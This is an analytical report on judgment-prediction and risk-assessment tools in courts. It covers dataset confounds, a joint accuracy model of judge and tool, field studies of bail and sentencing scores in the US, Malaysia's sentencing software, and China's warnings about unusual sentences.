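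A tool could at least show when its predictions are uncertain. In the study by Lera and colleagues, forecasts that gave a win or a loss a probability above 90% were right 95% to 97% of the time. A court could ask judges to study the less certain cases more carefully. RLJP explains its answers but gives no comparable probability. When none of the ten shortlisted answers fits its rules, it tries the others in random order, and a court could reasonably insist on a warning when this happens. Confidence figures would not solve the label problem, though, because a model can give a high probability to courts repeating a mistake.

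### Who the judge is, and other hidden signals

A model can also match a court's ruling for reasons unrelated to the case. Zambrano studied 18,937 rulings by French appeal courts on whether a child should live with the mother, the father or both after a separation. French law gives judges wide discretion in these decisions. Zambrano trained a separate model on each of 13 judges, who were given invented names to comply with privacy rules, and a pooled model on judges with fewer than 300 rulings each.

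The best single-judge model scored a macro-F1 of 92.85, against 82.63 for the best pooled model, which had far more data. The 92.85 is fragile because it rests on 63 test rulings, and the same judge's scores ranged from 81.94 to 92.85 across six runs. Zambrano's broader comparison is more convincing. It tested each single-judge model against the pooled one on that judge's own cases, using three standard learning methods. The single-judge model scored higher for all 13 judges with one method and for nine of 13 with each of the others. Some of this advantage could come from local cases rather than the judge's habits, because judges in different places may see different families.

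Zambrano's review describes a 2020 experiment in which a model predicted European Court of Human Rights decisions with 65% accuracy from the judges' surnames alone. It also describes a study of asylum cases in which the judge's identity and the hearing date predicted the outcome better than the applicant's credibility or grounds for fearing persecution did.

A high accuracy score is hard for a judge to interpret. A tool trained on one judge's past rulings would probably agree with that judge more often than a general tool would, but it would be nearly useless as a check because its advice would repeat the judge's own habits. A general tool reflects the habits of many judges. It may give a better second opinion, but some of its disagreement with any one judge will come from that mix of habits and not from the law.

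The custody models also made little use of some factors that French law lists as relevant, such as the parents' capacities and any violence between them. When Zambrano removed the information on behaviour and parenting problems, the pooled model's score hardly changed. When he removed what the parents had asked for and what the child wanted, it fell from about 0.79 to 0.61. This may mean that courts mostly grant what the parents request, which is useful for forecasting, but such a model would give a judge almost no help in weighing an allegation of violence.

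Some signals come from how researchers assembled the data. *Deconfounding Legal Judgment Prediction for European Court of Human Rights Cases* (Santosh, Xu and colleagues, 2022) examined a dataset with about 7,000 training cases. The dataset labeled about 2,600 of these "no violation," although the court had rejected them on formal grounds, such as a missed deadline, without examining the merits. The facts sections of these complaints almost always opened with a stock sentence about the applicant's name, nationality and legal representation, and their paragraph numbers were lower. As a result, the word "represented" and the paragraph numbers helped to predict the outcome. The length of the facts and the country accused also helped.

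A country's name or a paragraph number has no bearing on whether a state violated somebody's rights. Santosh and colleagues asked an expert on the court to list such misleading cues, then trained their models to ignore them. The models' focus then moved closer to the passages the expert considered relevant. The method is sensible, but it removes only the cues that somebody thinks to look for. A judge who sees the prediction but not the cues would struggle to notice when a misleading one produced it.

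### Classification as a step toward forecasting

Developers can reply that they have to start with published judgments, because courts release millions of these but rarely the files behind them. A model that learns how established facts lead to outcomes has learned part of what a forecaster needs, and other software can supply the facts.

Liu and colleagues had models first predict from the evidence what facts the judge would find, then predict the judgment from those facts. GPT-4o's accuracy rose from 50.67% to 51.47%, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet's from 50.80% to 52.58%. But in cases where the defendant had also submitted evidence, GPT-4o's accuracy fell from 50.91% to 49.39%. The extra step helped GPT-4o only when the defendant had submitted no evidence, and courts need more help when the defendant has submitted some.

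The reply is reasonable about training. Medvedeva and McBride accept that models may learn from finished judgments, and ask only that researchers test them on material that existed before the decision. The reply is a much weaker defence of the published scores. In 2023 they knew of no research showing that gains on the usual benchmarks lead to better forecasts, and the experiment with the European Court's early summaries suggested that they do not. A gain of a few points on CAIL2018 may show only that a system has become better at reading what judges write after they decide.

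A judge who has already settled the facts could type them into a tool like RLJP and ask only about the sentence. This is probably the fairest use of such a tool, because the text would resemble what the model saw in training. But if the judge already has a sentence in mind while writing the facts, the wording may lean toward it, and the prediction will then seem to confirm a decision that partly shaped it. A judge who mentions that the scooter thief's family repaid the owner may get a shorter prediction than one who leaves it out. A court could avoid this problem by running the tool earlier, on the indictment, but the tool would then be using the prosecutor's version of the facts.

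Medvedeva and McBride describe the most dependable test, which is to collect the material in pending cases, record the predictions and wait for the judgments. A court could do this without risk to defendants by running the tool on incoming cases and hiding the results from the judges. RLJP has not been tested this way, and its 54.72% on prison terms includes any help it got from the judges' wording.

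## Whether judges correct the tool: evidence from risk scores

A tool's mistake harms a defendant only if the judge lets it through. But judges can also do harm by rejecting advice that was right, so anyone who wants to know whether review helps has to count both. Let p be the share of cases in which the tool is right. Let k be the share of its right advice that the judge keeps, and c the share of its wrong advice that the judge replaces with the right answer. Together, the judge and the tool are right in this share of cases:

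joint accuracy = pk + (1 − p)c

The tool alone is right in a share p of cases. If judges correct a share c of its errors and keep a share k of its right answers, their review improves accuracy only if (1 − p)c is greater than p(1 − k), meaning that they correct more errors than they introduce.

Suppose a tool is right 90% of the time, and a judge keeps 95% of its right advice and corrects 30% of its errors. In 1,000 cases, the judge keeps 855 of the 900 right answers and corrects 30 of the 100 wrong ones, for a joint accuracy of 88.5%, compared with 90% for the tool alone. This judge would have to correct 45% of the errors to match the tool's accuracy. If the tool is right only 55% of the time, a judge who keeps 90% of its right advice and corrects half of its errors reaches 72%. That judge would need to correct only about 12% of the errors to match the tool.

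RLJP is in both situations at once. A judge who rejected 5% of its right charges would lose 48 cases in 1,000, and at 96% accuracy there are only 40 errors to catch, so even perfect vigilance could not make up the loss. On prison terms, which it gets right about 55% of the time, almost any attentive judge would improve on it. ("Right" here only means that the tool agrees with the court that decided the case.)

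A judge using a poor tool may be more accurate than the tool but less accurate than they would have been without it. For example, a judge might be right in 72% of cases with the tool but 75% alone.

Court records usually show how often judges override the tool, but that rate alone is not enough to work out k or c. Suppose a tool is right 80% of the time on a yes-or-no decision. If a judge reverses 18% of its advice at random, accuracy falls to about 69%, but if all the reversed cases are errors, it rises to 98%. Useful studies therefore compare judges' decisions with what defendants went on to do, or with decisions the same judges made without the tool.

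### One judge in Dane County

*Experimental Evaluation of Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making* (Imai, Jiang and colleagues, 2020) describes the first randomized trial of a risk score in real court decisions. It ran in Dane County, Wisconsin, from mid-2017 to the end of 2019. Soon after an arrest, a judge there decides whether to release the person on a signature bond (a signed promise to return to court) or to require cash bail. The tool, the Public Safety Assessment, rates the risk that the person will miss court and the risk of a new crime on a scale from one to six, and it flags a risk of violence. A fixed formula then turns these scores into a recommendation of signature bond or cash bail.

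A court employee numbered the cases as they arrived. Staff gave the judge a printout with the tool's scores, its recommendation and the record they were based on only if the case number was even. In every case the judge had a police officer's sworn account of the incident, and the defence lawyer sometimes added facts about the person's job and family.

Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues (2024) analysed 1,891 of these cases in *Does AI help humans make better decisions?* The table compares the judge's decisions with the recommendation, which the researchers knew even for cases where the judge did not see it.

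| Recommendation | Judge's decision | Judge did not see the score | Judge saw the score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Signature bond | Signature bond | 54.1% | 57.3% |
| Signature bond | Cash bail | 9.4% | 7.4% |
| Cash bail | Signature bond | 20.7% | 17.1% |
| Cash bail | Cash bail | 15.8% | 18.2% |

Judges agreed with the recommendation in 69.9% of cases when they had not seen it and in 75.5% when they had. Seeing it therefore raised agreement by only 5.6 percentage points, which removed a little under a fifth of the disagreements that would otherwise have occurred. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi report that judges who saw the score followed it 70% of the time, but in these figures that is the rate for judges who had not seen it. The share of people who got cash bail hardly changed, from 25.2% without the score to 25.6% with it.

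To learn whether the extra agreement improved decisions, the researchers had to deal with the same problem of missing outcomes that Kleinberg and colleagues faced in New York. Randomization gets around it. Suppose that in each group 30 people in every 100 would miss court if released on a signature bond. If the judge releases 20 of them without the score and 17 with it, the score has prevented three bad releases per 100 cases. The researchers don't need to know how many would miss court, because the difference would still be three if the true figure were 25 or 40. The same reasoning applies to people who would have come to court and did not need cash bail.

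The score made no significant difference to either kind of error, and the estimates were fairly precise. This suggests that the judge accepted slightly more right advice and slightly more wrong advice, and that the two roughly cancelled out. It was probably lucky that the judge did not defer more, because the tool tended to recommend unnecessary cash bail, especially for non-white arrestees. Ben-Michael and colleagues also gave the tool's inputs to Llama 3, an open language model, and asked it to decide each case. It was also harsher than the judge, though current models are much more capable.

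They then calculated when a court should show the judge the score. For predicting new crimes, the court should show it only in the rare cases with the violence flag and fairly high scores on both scales. Even this policy would have cut the error rate by just one percentage point.

The average may hide effects on particular groups. In their earlier analysis, Imai and colleagues found signs that the score made the judge more lenient with women and stricter with men rated as risky, although sex is not an input to the score. They found little effect on racial differences.

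The trial's main weakness is that the decisions came from a single judge, who may have been unusually good at the task or unusually reluctant to change habits. The 1,891 cases are also interim data, about 40% of the total enrolled.

### How the trial itself may have changed the judge

Raji and Liu (2025) argue in *Evaluating Prediction-based Interventions with Human Decision Makers In Mind* that most trials treat a judge's willingness to follow a tool as a fixed trait, when the trial's design can change it. For example, a judge who sees a score in only half of the cases may not make it part of their routine.

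In their simplest model, a judge defers to the tool more often the more often it appears. Suppose a judge who hardly ever sees the score defers to it in 20% of disagreements, and a judge who always sees it defers in 60%. In a trial that shows the score in half the cases, the judge defers in 40%. If the tool recommends cash bail for 10 more people per 100 than the judge would, the trial measures an increase of four per 100. If the court then adopted the tool for every case, the increase would be six.

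The trial can also overstate the effect. In another of their models, judges stop responding after too many high-risk warnings, and they would see twice as many under full use as in the trial. In a third model, judges lose trust as they watch the tool make mistakes.

Raji and Liu simulated these models on the Dane County data. Depending on how they assigned the scored cases to simulated judges, the estimated effect changed by up to ten times for non-white women but hardly at all for white men. Only 154 of the 1,891 people were non-white women, so the largest change is also the least reliable. Imai and colleagues had tested whether one case affected the next and found no sign that it did. Raji and Liu reply that this test could not detect the problem, because reshuffling the order of the cases leaves the judge's overall exposure the same.

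This argument is about how judges might behave, not evidence of how any judge did. Still, it weakens the Dane County result as a forecast of what happens when a court shows a tool in every case. Randomizing judges as well as cases, so that some judges always see the tool and others never do, would solve this problem, but it requires far more than one judge.

### Selective leniency in Virginia and Kentucky

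Virginia gives judges risk scores when they sentence people for felonies, with the aim of keeping low-risk offenders out of prison. Stevenson and Doleac (2019), in *Algorithmic Risk Assessment in the Hands of Humans*, found that the scores led judges to give longer sentences to high scorers and shorter ones to low scorers. But they found no robust evidence that reoffending fell, and judges appeared to use the scores less over time. The version published in 2024 reports no detectable gain in public safety and no fall in incarceration.

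Part of the reason is that judges stayed lenient with young defendants. Youth is one of the strongest predictors of reoffending, so the tool rated young defendants as high risk. Judges have long given young people lighter sentences because they consider them less to blame. If every judge had followed the recommendations, the biggest change would have been more imprisonment of people under 23 relative to older defendants.

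Stevenson and Doleac suggest that earlier research may have overestimated judges' mistakes, because sentences have aims other than preventing crime. The formula at the start of this section has the same problem, since k and c are undefined until somebody decides what counts as the right answer.

The departures by race are harder to defend. According to Dyevre and Shahvaroughi's summary of the published study, judges departed from the advice toward leniency for defendants who were young, married or employed, and toward longer sentences for Black defendants. This doesn't show that the tool worsened racial disparities, since judges may have treated Black defendants more harshly before it arrived. The 2019 version found no evidence that the scores had changed racial disparities across the state, though Black defendants' sentences rose relative to other defendants' in the courts that seemed to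 use the scores most.

Evidence from Kentucky makes it possible to study the effect of a recommendation separately from that of a prediction, which most studies mix together. Before June 2011, bail judges in Kentucky already saw each defendant's predicted risk. From that month they also received a recommendation not to require money bail, but only for defendants below a certain score. *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations* (Albright, 2024) compares these defendants with higher-risk ones, for whom nothing had changed, before and after the reform. Decisions without money bail rose by 10 to 15 percentage points, a relative increase of about 50%. Another version of the paper reports an increase of 30% to 40% for defendants close to the cut-off.

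The judges had learned nothing new about the defendants, so better information cannot explain the change. Albright's explanation is that judges take the blame when someone they release commits a violent crime, but some of that blame goes to the legislature if its own tool recommended release.

*Algorithmic Recommendations When the Stakes Are High* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2024) fits this explanation. It found that just before the vote, bail judges up for re-election became much more likely to follow advice to detain high-risk defendants. Their behaviour returned to normal soon afterwards, and misconduct by released defendants changed little.

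Kentucky's reform also widened a racial gap. Among defendants with identical scores, Black defendants gained less from the lenient advice than white defendants did. Albright traces the gap mainly to differences between judges, rather than to judges rejecting the advice when the defendant was Black. Judges who handled more Black defendants were less likely to follow the advice for defendants of any race.

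In an invented example, one judge follows the lenient advice 40% of the time and sees 80 Black and 20 white defendants. Another follows it 70% of the time and sees 20 Black and 80 white defendants. Each judge treats both groups alike, yet 46 of the 100 Black defendants benefit from the advice, compared with 64 of the 100 white defendants. Because both judges are already impartial, training them to be impartial would not close this gap.

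### What the better judges used

*Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2023) examines 37,855 bail cases that 62 judges decided in a large city in the eastern United States between October 2016 and March 2020. A risk tool recommended release or detention in each case. The judges overrode 12% of the recommendations to release and 54% of those to detain, or 18% overall.

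An override may reflect a judge's leniency rather than a mistake, so the researchers compared each judge with the tool at the same release rate. For a judge who released 85% of defendants, they asked how many would have missed court or been arrested again if the tool had chosen which 85% to release.

That required estimating how often detained defendants would have committed misconduct if released, which the researchers did using the near-random assignment of cases to judges. Suppose that, among defendants below some risk score, judges who release 80% see misconduct in 14% of those released, and judges who release 90% see it in 15%. Extending the line to a release rate of 100% gives an estimated misconduct rate of 16% for the whole group. The estimate depends on how well the line fits beyond the observed release rates, but many judges released nearly everyone at most scores, so the extrapolation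 is usually short.

On average, misconduct was 2.4 percentage points higher than it would have been under the tool. About 90% of the judges did worse than the tool, and the other 10% beat it on both accuracy and fairness. Nearly 70% of the judges overrode it no better than chance.

These better judges overrode the tool about as often as the other judges, and for defendants who looked similar on the facts the tool used. Their politics and years of experience were also similar, although far fewer of them had worked in law enforcement. They did better because of how they handled facts that the tool left out. To check this, the researchers trained a model to predict each judge's decisions from the tool's inputs alone. The better judges outperformed their models and the others did worse than theirs, so the extra facts helped the better judges and misled the rest.

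In a survey, the better judges said they gave weight to mental health, drug use and whether the defendant could afford bail. They tended to set conditions such as treatment or counselling instead of money bail. The weaker judges gave far more weight to demographic facts such as race. They also gave too much weight to an out-of-state address, which predicts little, and too little to warnings that court staff had noted in the file.

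Unrelated events also affected the weaker judges' decisions. According to the National Bureau of Economic Research summary *Algorithms, Judicial Discretion, and Pretrial Decisions* (2024), after these judges heard the case of a person arrested for a serious violent crime while on release, their release rate for other defendants fell by up to about 12 percentage points. The better judges showed no such drop.

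Angelova and colleagues can estimate the share of good judges much more reliably than they can identify those judges. They say their estimates for individual judges are mostly too imprecise to show which ones are better, so these estimates give courts little basis for letting only the better judges override the tool.

The study also undermines the argument that assisted prediction is acceptable because the judge has seen the defendant. Judges in this city generally decided from a written report before the hearing. Hearings took less than five minutes by video link, and the judges typically asked the defendant nothing. The best judges did better than the tool by reading the report more carefully. Judges who hold a proper hearing might add more, but this study can't show whether they do.

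### Tools that judges ignored

If a judge never looks at a tool's advice, the joint accuracy of judge and tool is just the judge's own accuracy. This seems to have happened in Pennsylvania, which introduced a risk tool for sentencing in July 2020. Pruss (2023), in *Ghosting the Machine*, interviewed 15 criminal judges there. Only two regularly consulted the tool, and neither could remember it ever affecting a decision. Five called it "useless" or "worthless".

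The tool's design explains much of this. Critics had warned that the tool could worsen racial bias, so the state's sentencing commission removed the most disputed parts, including the score. This left a small box on the sentencing form that reads "Additional Information" if the defendant's risk is low or high, and "NA" if it is in between. The box is meant to prompt the judge to order a background report, but the judges had settled habits about those reports, and nearly half found them unhelpful. Several did not know where the box was. One did not believe that the county used such a tool and phoned a supervisor during the interview.

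Some judges also expressed distrust of algorithms, though usually as a secondary reason. One spoke of being "elected to be a judge, not a robot". Yet most wanted more data about sentencing, and some were enthusiastic about a more detailed risk report that their county used. The sample is small, and only 17% of the judges Pruss approached agreed to talk. Those who did were probably more interested in such tools than most judges, which makes their indifference more significant. The commission's analysis also found no effect on sentencing.

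People in laboratory experiments can't ignore a tool so easily, because the experimenters show them its advice. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi describe a 2019 experiment in which Ben Green and Yiling Chen asked people to predict how defendants would behave. Those who saw a risk score predicted better than those who did not, but significantly worse than the score alone. False positives fell for both Black and white defendants, yet among high-risk defendants the advice affected the two groups differently. In *Does Algorithmic Uncertainty Sway Human Experts?*, Lee, Alvero and colleagues (2026) report from the same line of research that risk scores can change how people weigh risk against other considerations. An accurate score could therefore lead to worse decisions by leading people to give risk too much weight.

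Another experiment in the review found much less influence. Participants changed their predictions in only 7% of cases after seeing the advice. Such experiments mostly recruit members of the public online, who read a short description and have no responsibility for what happens to anybody.

### Rubber-stamping and arbitrary override

Human final authority can fail because judges accept whatever the tool recommends, or because they override it for bad reasons. The courtroom evidence points much more clearly to bad overrides. Judges in the eastern city rejected more than half of the recommendations to detain, and Pennsylvania's judges hardly noticed their tool. In Virginia, judges used the tool less over time, whereas growing automation bias would have increased its use.

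Dyevre and Shahvaroughi reach a similar conclusion in their review. They find that risk tools have had at most modest effects on bail and sentencing, and they see no sign that judges rely on the tools too much. They did not search the literature exhaustively, and nearly all the studies are American.

The largest effects in the review come from an analysis that pooled 22 observational studies. The odds of incarceration were 0.63 times as high when risk tools were used. If 30% of defendants would be jailed without a tool, that corresponds to about 21% with one. But more than half of the studies had a serious risk of bias, and the research team rated the evidence as weak.

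The review's reassurance about over-reliance is fair as a description of average behaviour, but a judge can override a tool often and still miss its mistakes. The safeguard depends on c, and evidence on c is thin and mixed. Lee and colleagues cite an experiment in which human monitors were least likely to step in when the recommendations were least accurate. They also cite a study of child welfare staff who screen calls about possible neglect. The staff were less likely to follow a score when it misestimated the family's risk, even though overriding it required a supervisor's approval. This is the best sign here that trained people can catch a tool's errors during ordinary work, but it does not come from a court.

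A weak tool is also easy to resist. In one of the reviews that Dyevre and Shahvaroughi cite, bail tools ranged from 0.64 to 0.73 on the standard measure of how well a score separates people who go on to offend from those who don't, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Judges who don't defer to such a tool may just have noticed how often it is wrong.

The two failures call for opposite remedies, so a single rule for all tools is a bad idea. If a court requires written reasons for every override, judges will probably keep more of the right advice (k) and correct less of the wrong advice (c). For a tool that is right 90% of the time, suppose k rises from 0.95 to 0.99 and c falls from 0.30 to 0.15. Joint accuracy then rises from 0.885 to 0.906, and the judge now does slightly better than the tool alone. For a tool that is right 55% of the time, suppose k rises from 0.90 to 0.97 and c falls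 from 0.50 to 0.25. Joint accuracy then falls from 0.72 to about 0.65.

By this reasoning, a court that used RLJP might reasonably require judges to explain departures from the predicted charge but not from the predicted prison term. The size of these shifts is a guess. A rule that protects accuracy on average may also be unacceptable to a defendant whose unusual case the judge no longer stops to consider.

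### From risk scores to predicted judgments

Of these findings, the Kentucky result gives the most reason to worry that a tool predicting the judgment will sway judges. Judges there responded to a bare recommendation even though it told them nothing new about the defendant, and a predicted judgment is in effect a recommendation. The prediction may also protect judges from criticism, because one who imposes the usual seven months on the man with the scooter can point out that other courts would have done the same.

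Correcting an error is also harder. A bail case has two options, so a judge who rejects wrong advice automatically reaches the right answer. A judge who rightly rejects a predicted sentence of seven months still has to find the correct one among the other nine of RLJP's ten sentence-length classes, so c will be lower for an equally alert judge.

Judges would also get less practice at spotting a bad tool when sentencing than when setting bail. A bail judge sometimes learns that a person the tool rated as safe never came to court. After sentencing, a judge gets no comparable feedback except from an occasional appeal. Raji and Liu model a loss of trust in which judges respond less to a tool as they see more of its errors, but this can happen only if someone sees the errors.

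On the other side, judges' daily practice in sentencing should still help them recognize an absurd prediction.

The field experiment most similar to judgment prediction comes from university admissions. Lee and colleagues studied 19,545 applications to a selective American university, where officers saw a score from one to ten estimating each applicant's chance of admission. The scores came from models trained on the university's past decisions, as judgment prediction models are trained on past rulings. The researchers built two models that were about equally accurate but gave different scores to more than 70% of applicants, then randomized which model's score the officer saw.

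Applicants who happened to get the higher score were not meaningfully more likely to be admitted. This is encouraging because it suggests that experts who read the whole file are not easily swayed by arbitrary differences between models. It also means the score did little to improve decisions. Nobody told the officers what to decide. They saw a coarse number that they could use to choose what to read first, whereas a predicted sentence in months is much closer to a finished decision.

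Language models differ even more from the tools in these studies. A risk score comes on a printout without a supporting argument, while a language model can write several persuasive pages defending a wrong sentencing decision. Green's review found that explanations can make people trust wrong answers more. Posner and Saran tested language models as judges, so their results cannot show how a human judge would treat the same opinion as advice.

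Language models may also take over the work that made the best bail judges better. Those judges used notes about mental illness, drug use and money that the risk tool could not process, but a language model can read them. If it uses the notes well, p goes up and the judge has less to add beyond what only the hearing reveals. If it misreads them, the judge has to notice a mistake inside a plausible paragraph, which is harder than noticing that a form left something out.

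A court could measure k and c directly before it used such a tool in real cases. It would give its judges closed or invented case files with the tool's advice attached and errors planted in some of them, such as a wrong charge or a sentence that ignores a repayment. Other judges would decide the same files without the advice. The court would learn how many planted errors the judges missed, how much good advice they rejected, and whether they would have done better without the tool. Judges who know they are taking a test will check more carefully than they do in ordinary work, so the results would be a best case. If they still miss the planted errors, giving judges final authority can't make the tool safe.

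## Tools that recommend the judgment itself

Since February 2020, magistrates in the Malaysian states of Sabah and Sarawak have been able to consult software that recommends a sentence. Because they see something close to a predicted prison term, their experience is more relevant to judgment prediction than studies of risk scores are. Chinese courts use related software to flag sentences that depart from the usual ones. In Los Angeles, a court has helped design an assistant that checks whether a creditor is entitled to win.

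### Malaysia's sentencing tool

Sarawak Information Systems, a state government company, built the tool with the judiciary, using cases that the two states' courts decided between 2014 and 2019. Mohd Nizam's law dissertation, *Seeing Eye to AI* (2021), reports from an interview with the courts' AI committee that the work took about six months. The committee chose the factors that lawyers most often raise in drug possession cases, and the magistrate types these into a form. According to the Oxford Institute of Technology and Justice's *Malaysia* (2026), the factors include the offender's age, nationality, occupation, marital status and criminal record, and the quantity of drugs. *How courts in Sabah and Sarawak are sentencing*, Liew's interview with the region's chief judge, adds gender. Unlike RLJP, the tool does not take a description of the crime as input, so a fact with no place on the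 form cannot affect the recommendation.

The Sun Malaysia's *Sabah court uses AI to sentence drug offenders* describes the first hearing. An unemployed 26-year-old man pleaded guilty to possessing 0.16 grams of methamphetamine. His lawyer, Hamid Ismail, asked for a good behaviour bond, and the prosecutor asked for prison, saying the offence was rampant in Sabah. After hearing both sides, the magistrate, Jessica Ombou Kakayun, opened the tool on a large screen, entered the man's details and clicked a button. The magistrate said it recommended nine months "based on a higher estimated probability of 52.56%", then asked whether the man still wanted to plead guilty and invited both sides to comment on the recommendation. Nobody changed position, and the magistrate sentenced him to nine months.

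This procedure had two strengths. The magistrate heard the arguments before seeing the number, and both sides saw it in time to answer. But the magistrate did not record a provisional sentence first, so nobody can tell whether the magistrate arrived at nine months independently. The chance to change a plea helps a defendant who would otherwise be guessing at the sentence, but it also makes the decision to plead guilty depend partly on a forecast that nobody in the room can check.

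It isn't clear what the 52.56% measured. The word "higher" suggests that the tool compared two outcomes, perhaps prison and a fine. If so, it scored them almost equally, which is hard to tell from a recommendation of nine months in prison. Khong and Ho (2022), in *Artificial Intelligence in Malaysian Courts*, also had to hypothesize how the tool works. They discuss linear regression, which estimates a quantity such as a number of months, and logistic regression, which estimates the probability of an outcome.

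Ismail also represented the second defendant that day, Denis Modili, a father of seven who had 0.01 grams. Ismail objected that "the Court should confine its mind to materials available in the court" and feared that the tool would affect the magistrate's thinking, according to the New Straits Times' *Malaysian judiciary makes history, uses AI in sentencing* (2020). The magistrate replied that it would help by using data based on both sides' arguments. The tool recommended ten months, a month more than for the first man, who had sixteen times as much of the drug. Modili was already serving eight months for another drug offence, which may explain the difference. But the tool didn't show how much each factor had added to the recommendation, so Ismail had little basis for challenging it.

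The magistrate sentenced Modili to twelve months to deter others. The Sun Malaysia's *AI must remain assistive tool not decision maker says former judge* reports that Harmindar Singh Dhaliwal, a former judge of Malaysia's highest court, later cited this sentence as showing that human judgment must prevail. The example is awkward because the High Court reduced the sentence on appeal without explaining why, so the magistrate may have been wrong to override the tool.

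Ismail told Chandran (2022), in *As Malaysia tests AI court sentencing, some lawyers fear for justice*, that using the tool was unconstitutional because Malaysia's Criminal Procedure Code does not provide for it. He also said that "the AI acts like a senior judge", and thought that a young magistrate might accept its recommendation without question and that many lawyers would not appeal. His objection about secrecy has some support. Before the launch, the region's chief judge had promised that "we will disclose the algorithm", according to The Sun Malaysia's *AI apps to assists judges in giving out prison sentences*. But in August 2021 the committee told Mohd Nizam that the code was confidential. The courts hoped to own the model eventually so that defendants could see how it worked.

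The Khazanah Research Institute, a Malaysian think tank, analysed cases from the two states and found that judges followed the tool's recommendation in a third of them, Chandran reports. This is the best available figure. Some judges gave lighter sentences because of mitigating factors, and others gave heavier ones because they thought the recommended sentence too weak a deterrent.

A rate of one third makes it unlikely that judges were simply approving the recommendations, but it is much weaker evidence of how much the recommendations influenced them. A magistrate who had four months in mind, saw a recommendation of ten and imposed eight would count as departing from the recommendation, even though it had doubled the sentence.

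Magistrates who are free to depart from a recommendation can also impose a harsher sentence, not only a lighter one. In a 2021 assault case in Kuala Lumpur, the tool proposed a fine of 800 to 1,000 ringgit and the magistrate imposed 1,800. In 2025 the High Court in Sandakan heard an appeal from a man with 0.07 grams of methamphetamine, who argued that his ten-month sentence, which the tool had recommended, was excessive. The court upheld the sentence because the magistrate had considered the relevant factors and applied the right principles. As in Loomis, the court decided the appeal on the judge's reasons and left the recommendation itself largely untested.

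The company removed race from the algorithm in response to worries about bias. The Khazanah institute called such measures valuable but said they "do not make the system perfect", and noted that five years of cases was a limited basis for training. The form still asks for nationality, occupation and marital status, so the tool could learn to repeat any harsher treatment of foreign or unemployed defendants, and some of that effect would probably fall along racial lines. Removing race also makes racial disparities harder to detect, unless the courts record race elsewhere for an audit.

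It is hard to establish how widely courts use the tool. Both chief judges who spoke publicly about it said that it covered rape as well as drug possession, but the committee told Mohd Nizam that it covered only drug possession. The Sun Malaysia reported that the courts also planned to add a theft offence. The Vibes' *Artificial intelligence in M'sian courts sends shivers* reported that in July 2021 the federal judiciary announced a version for lower courts in Peninsular Malaysia, which judges would use internally as a "quick guide and reference". Courts in Kuala Lumpur tried it on 20 types of crime. The Malaysian Bar complained that it had received no guidelines and that criminal lawyers had been given no chance to comment.

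According to the Oxford institute, the peninsular version based its recommendations on past cases from Sabah and Sarawak. That seems a serious flaw. If magistrates in Sabah had been strict about drugs because the offence was rampant there, a defendant in Kuala Lumpur could get a longer sentence for a reason that did not apply in Kuala Lumpur.

The University of Sydney's *Exploring AI in criminal justice* (2025) reported in June 2025 that Peninsular Malaysia was gradually introducing the tools, and announced a study of Malaysian judges' and magistrates' views of them. But in December 2025 the Chief Justice, Wan Ahmad Farid Wan Salleh, told reporters that the judiciary was still exploring their use there (Malay Mail, 2025). He added that magistrates in Sabah and Sarawak were "not bound" by the tools' suggestions. To show what only a human can weigh, he compared a thief facing an eleventh charge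 with someone who steals to feed a hungry baby. The second case is the better example, because the form already includes a defendant's record but has no field for motive.

### Warnings about unusual sentences in China

A magistrate in Sabah who ignores the recommendation mainly risks an appeal, while a Chinese judge who departs from the usual sentence may have to satisfy a superior before issuing the judgment.

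The policy behind this is "similar judgments for similar cases". The Supreme People's Court promoted it during the 2014 to 2017 reforms to ensure "effective supervision of trial activities", according to China Justice Observer's *Similar Judgments for Similar Cases* (2019). So from early on, the aim was to supervise judges as well as inform them. In February 2019, the court's next reform plan called for a better system of compulsory reports on similar cases.

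The Diplomat (2019) describes the software's two main functions. One searches a database of past judgments and shows the judge similar ones. The other compares the judge's decision with those judgments and sends a warning if it differs significantly. Suppose the judge in the scooter case drafts a sentence of five months, and most courts have given seven or eight for thefts of the same value with a confession. In 2019 the warning would have gone automatically to the judge's superiors, prompting them to look into the case. At the time, courts used this function mainly to monitor criminal sentences.

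Systems seem to vary in who sees the warning. The Jamestown Foundation describes one in which each court decides beforehand what kinds of cases to flag, and the warning goes to a higher-ranked court. A person there decides whether the case needs more supervision. If it does, the higher court guides the lower one through the same system. Luo (2026), in *Algorithmic Control and Judicial Conformity*, draws on fieldwork and documents to describe alerts that appear when a draft diverges from earlier rulings or administrative guidelines. Some platforms also propose a correction. The judge must justify the deviation to the court's leadership before going ahead.

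This arrangement leaves the decision to the judge but makes it easier to follow the norm. Changing five months to seven takes a few seconds and ends the matter. Keeping five means writing a justification, waiting for an answer and drawing the attention of people who influence the judge's career. Chinese courts can also reopen a judge's old decisions in an internal review, where having followed the norm is an easy defence. A judge with many cases might therefore keep five months only when the reasons are very strong, not just good.

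The 2022 opinion lets judges decline AI assistance, but declining would not help much if a superior still received the warning. One provincial high court told Luo that the change was a move from "person-watching-person to algorithm-watching-person".

The warning comes after the judge has drafted a decision, but it can still influence the draft, because a judge who knows that a warning may follow can avoid it by checking the norm first. Luo reports that judges start from the recommended outcome and then look for precedents to justify it. The warning may therefore not be as harmless as the after-the-fact checks that the EU's AI Act may exempt from its high-risk category.

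The warnings also flag only unusual decisions, which are not always the wrong ones. If a court usually gives seven months for theft, a judge who gives the parent of the hungry baby seven months gets no warning, but one who shows mercy may. The pressure to conform depends on how the court sets the threshold. If it flags every sentence more than three months from the average, warnings will become rare as judges conform. If it flags the most extreme tenth of sentences, it will keep flagging a tenth however alike sentences become, so the pressure will continue.

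A reasonable argument for the system is that a four-year sentence for the scooter could result from a bribe or a typing error, and a colleague's second look might save the defendant from it. Appeal courts also correct outlying sentences, and few people regard that as an attack on judges. But an appeal comes after the judgment and the defendant can argue it, whereas the defendant has no part in an internal exchange between a judge and a superior. If the guidance came from the court that would hear the appeal, the defendant would also be appealing to a court that had already given its view of the sentence.

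The system cut judges' average workload by more than a third, according to a paper in a journal of the Chinese Academy of Engineering cited by The Decoder. The Decoder also reports that the law professor Zhang Linghan warned that the system limits judges' discretion and makes people dependent on technology. Luo doesn't count the alerts or the judges who kept their decisions after receiving one, so the size of the effect on sentences is unknown. The account of how the alerts put pressure on judges is plausible, but measuring the effect would require comparing sentences from before and after a court switched them on.

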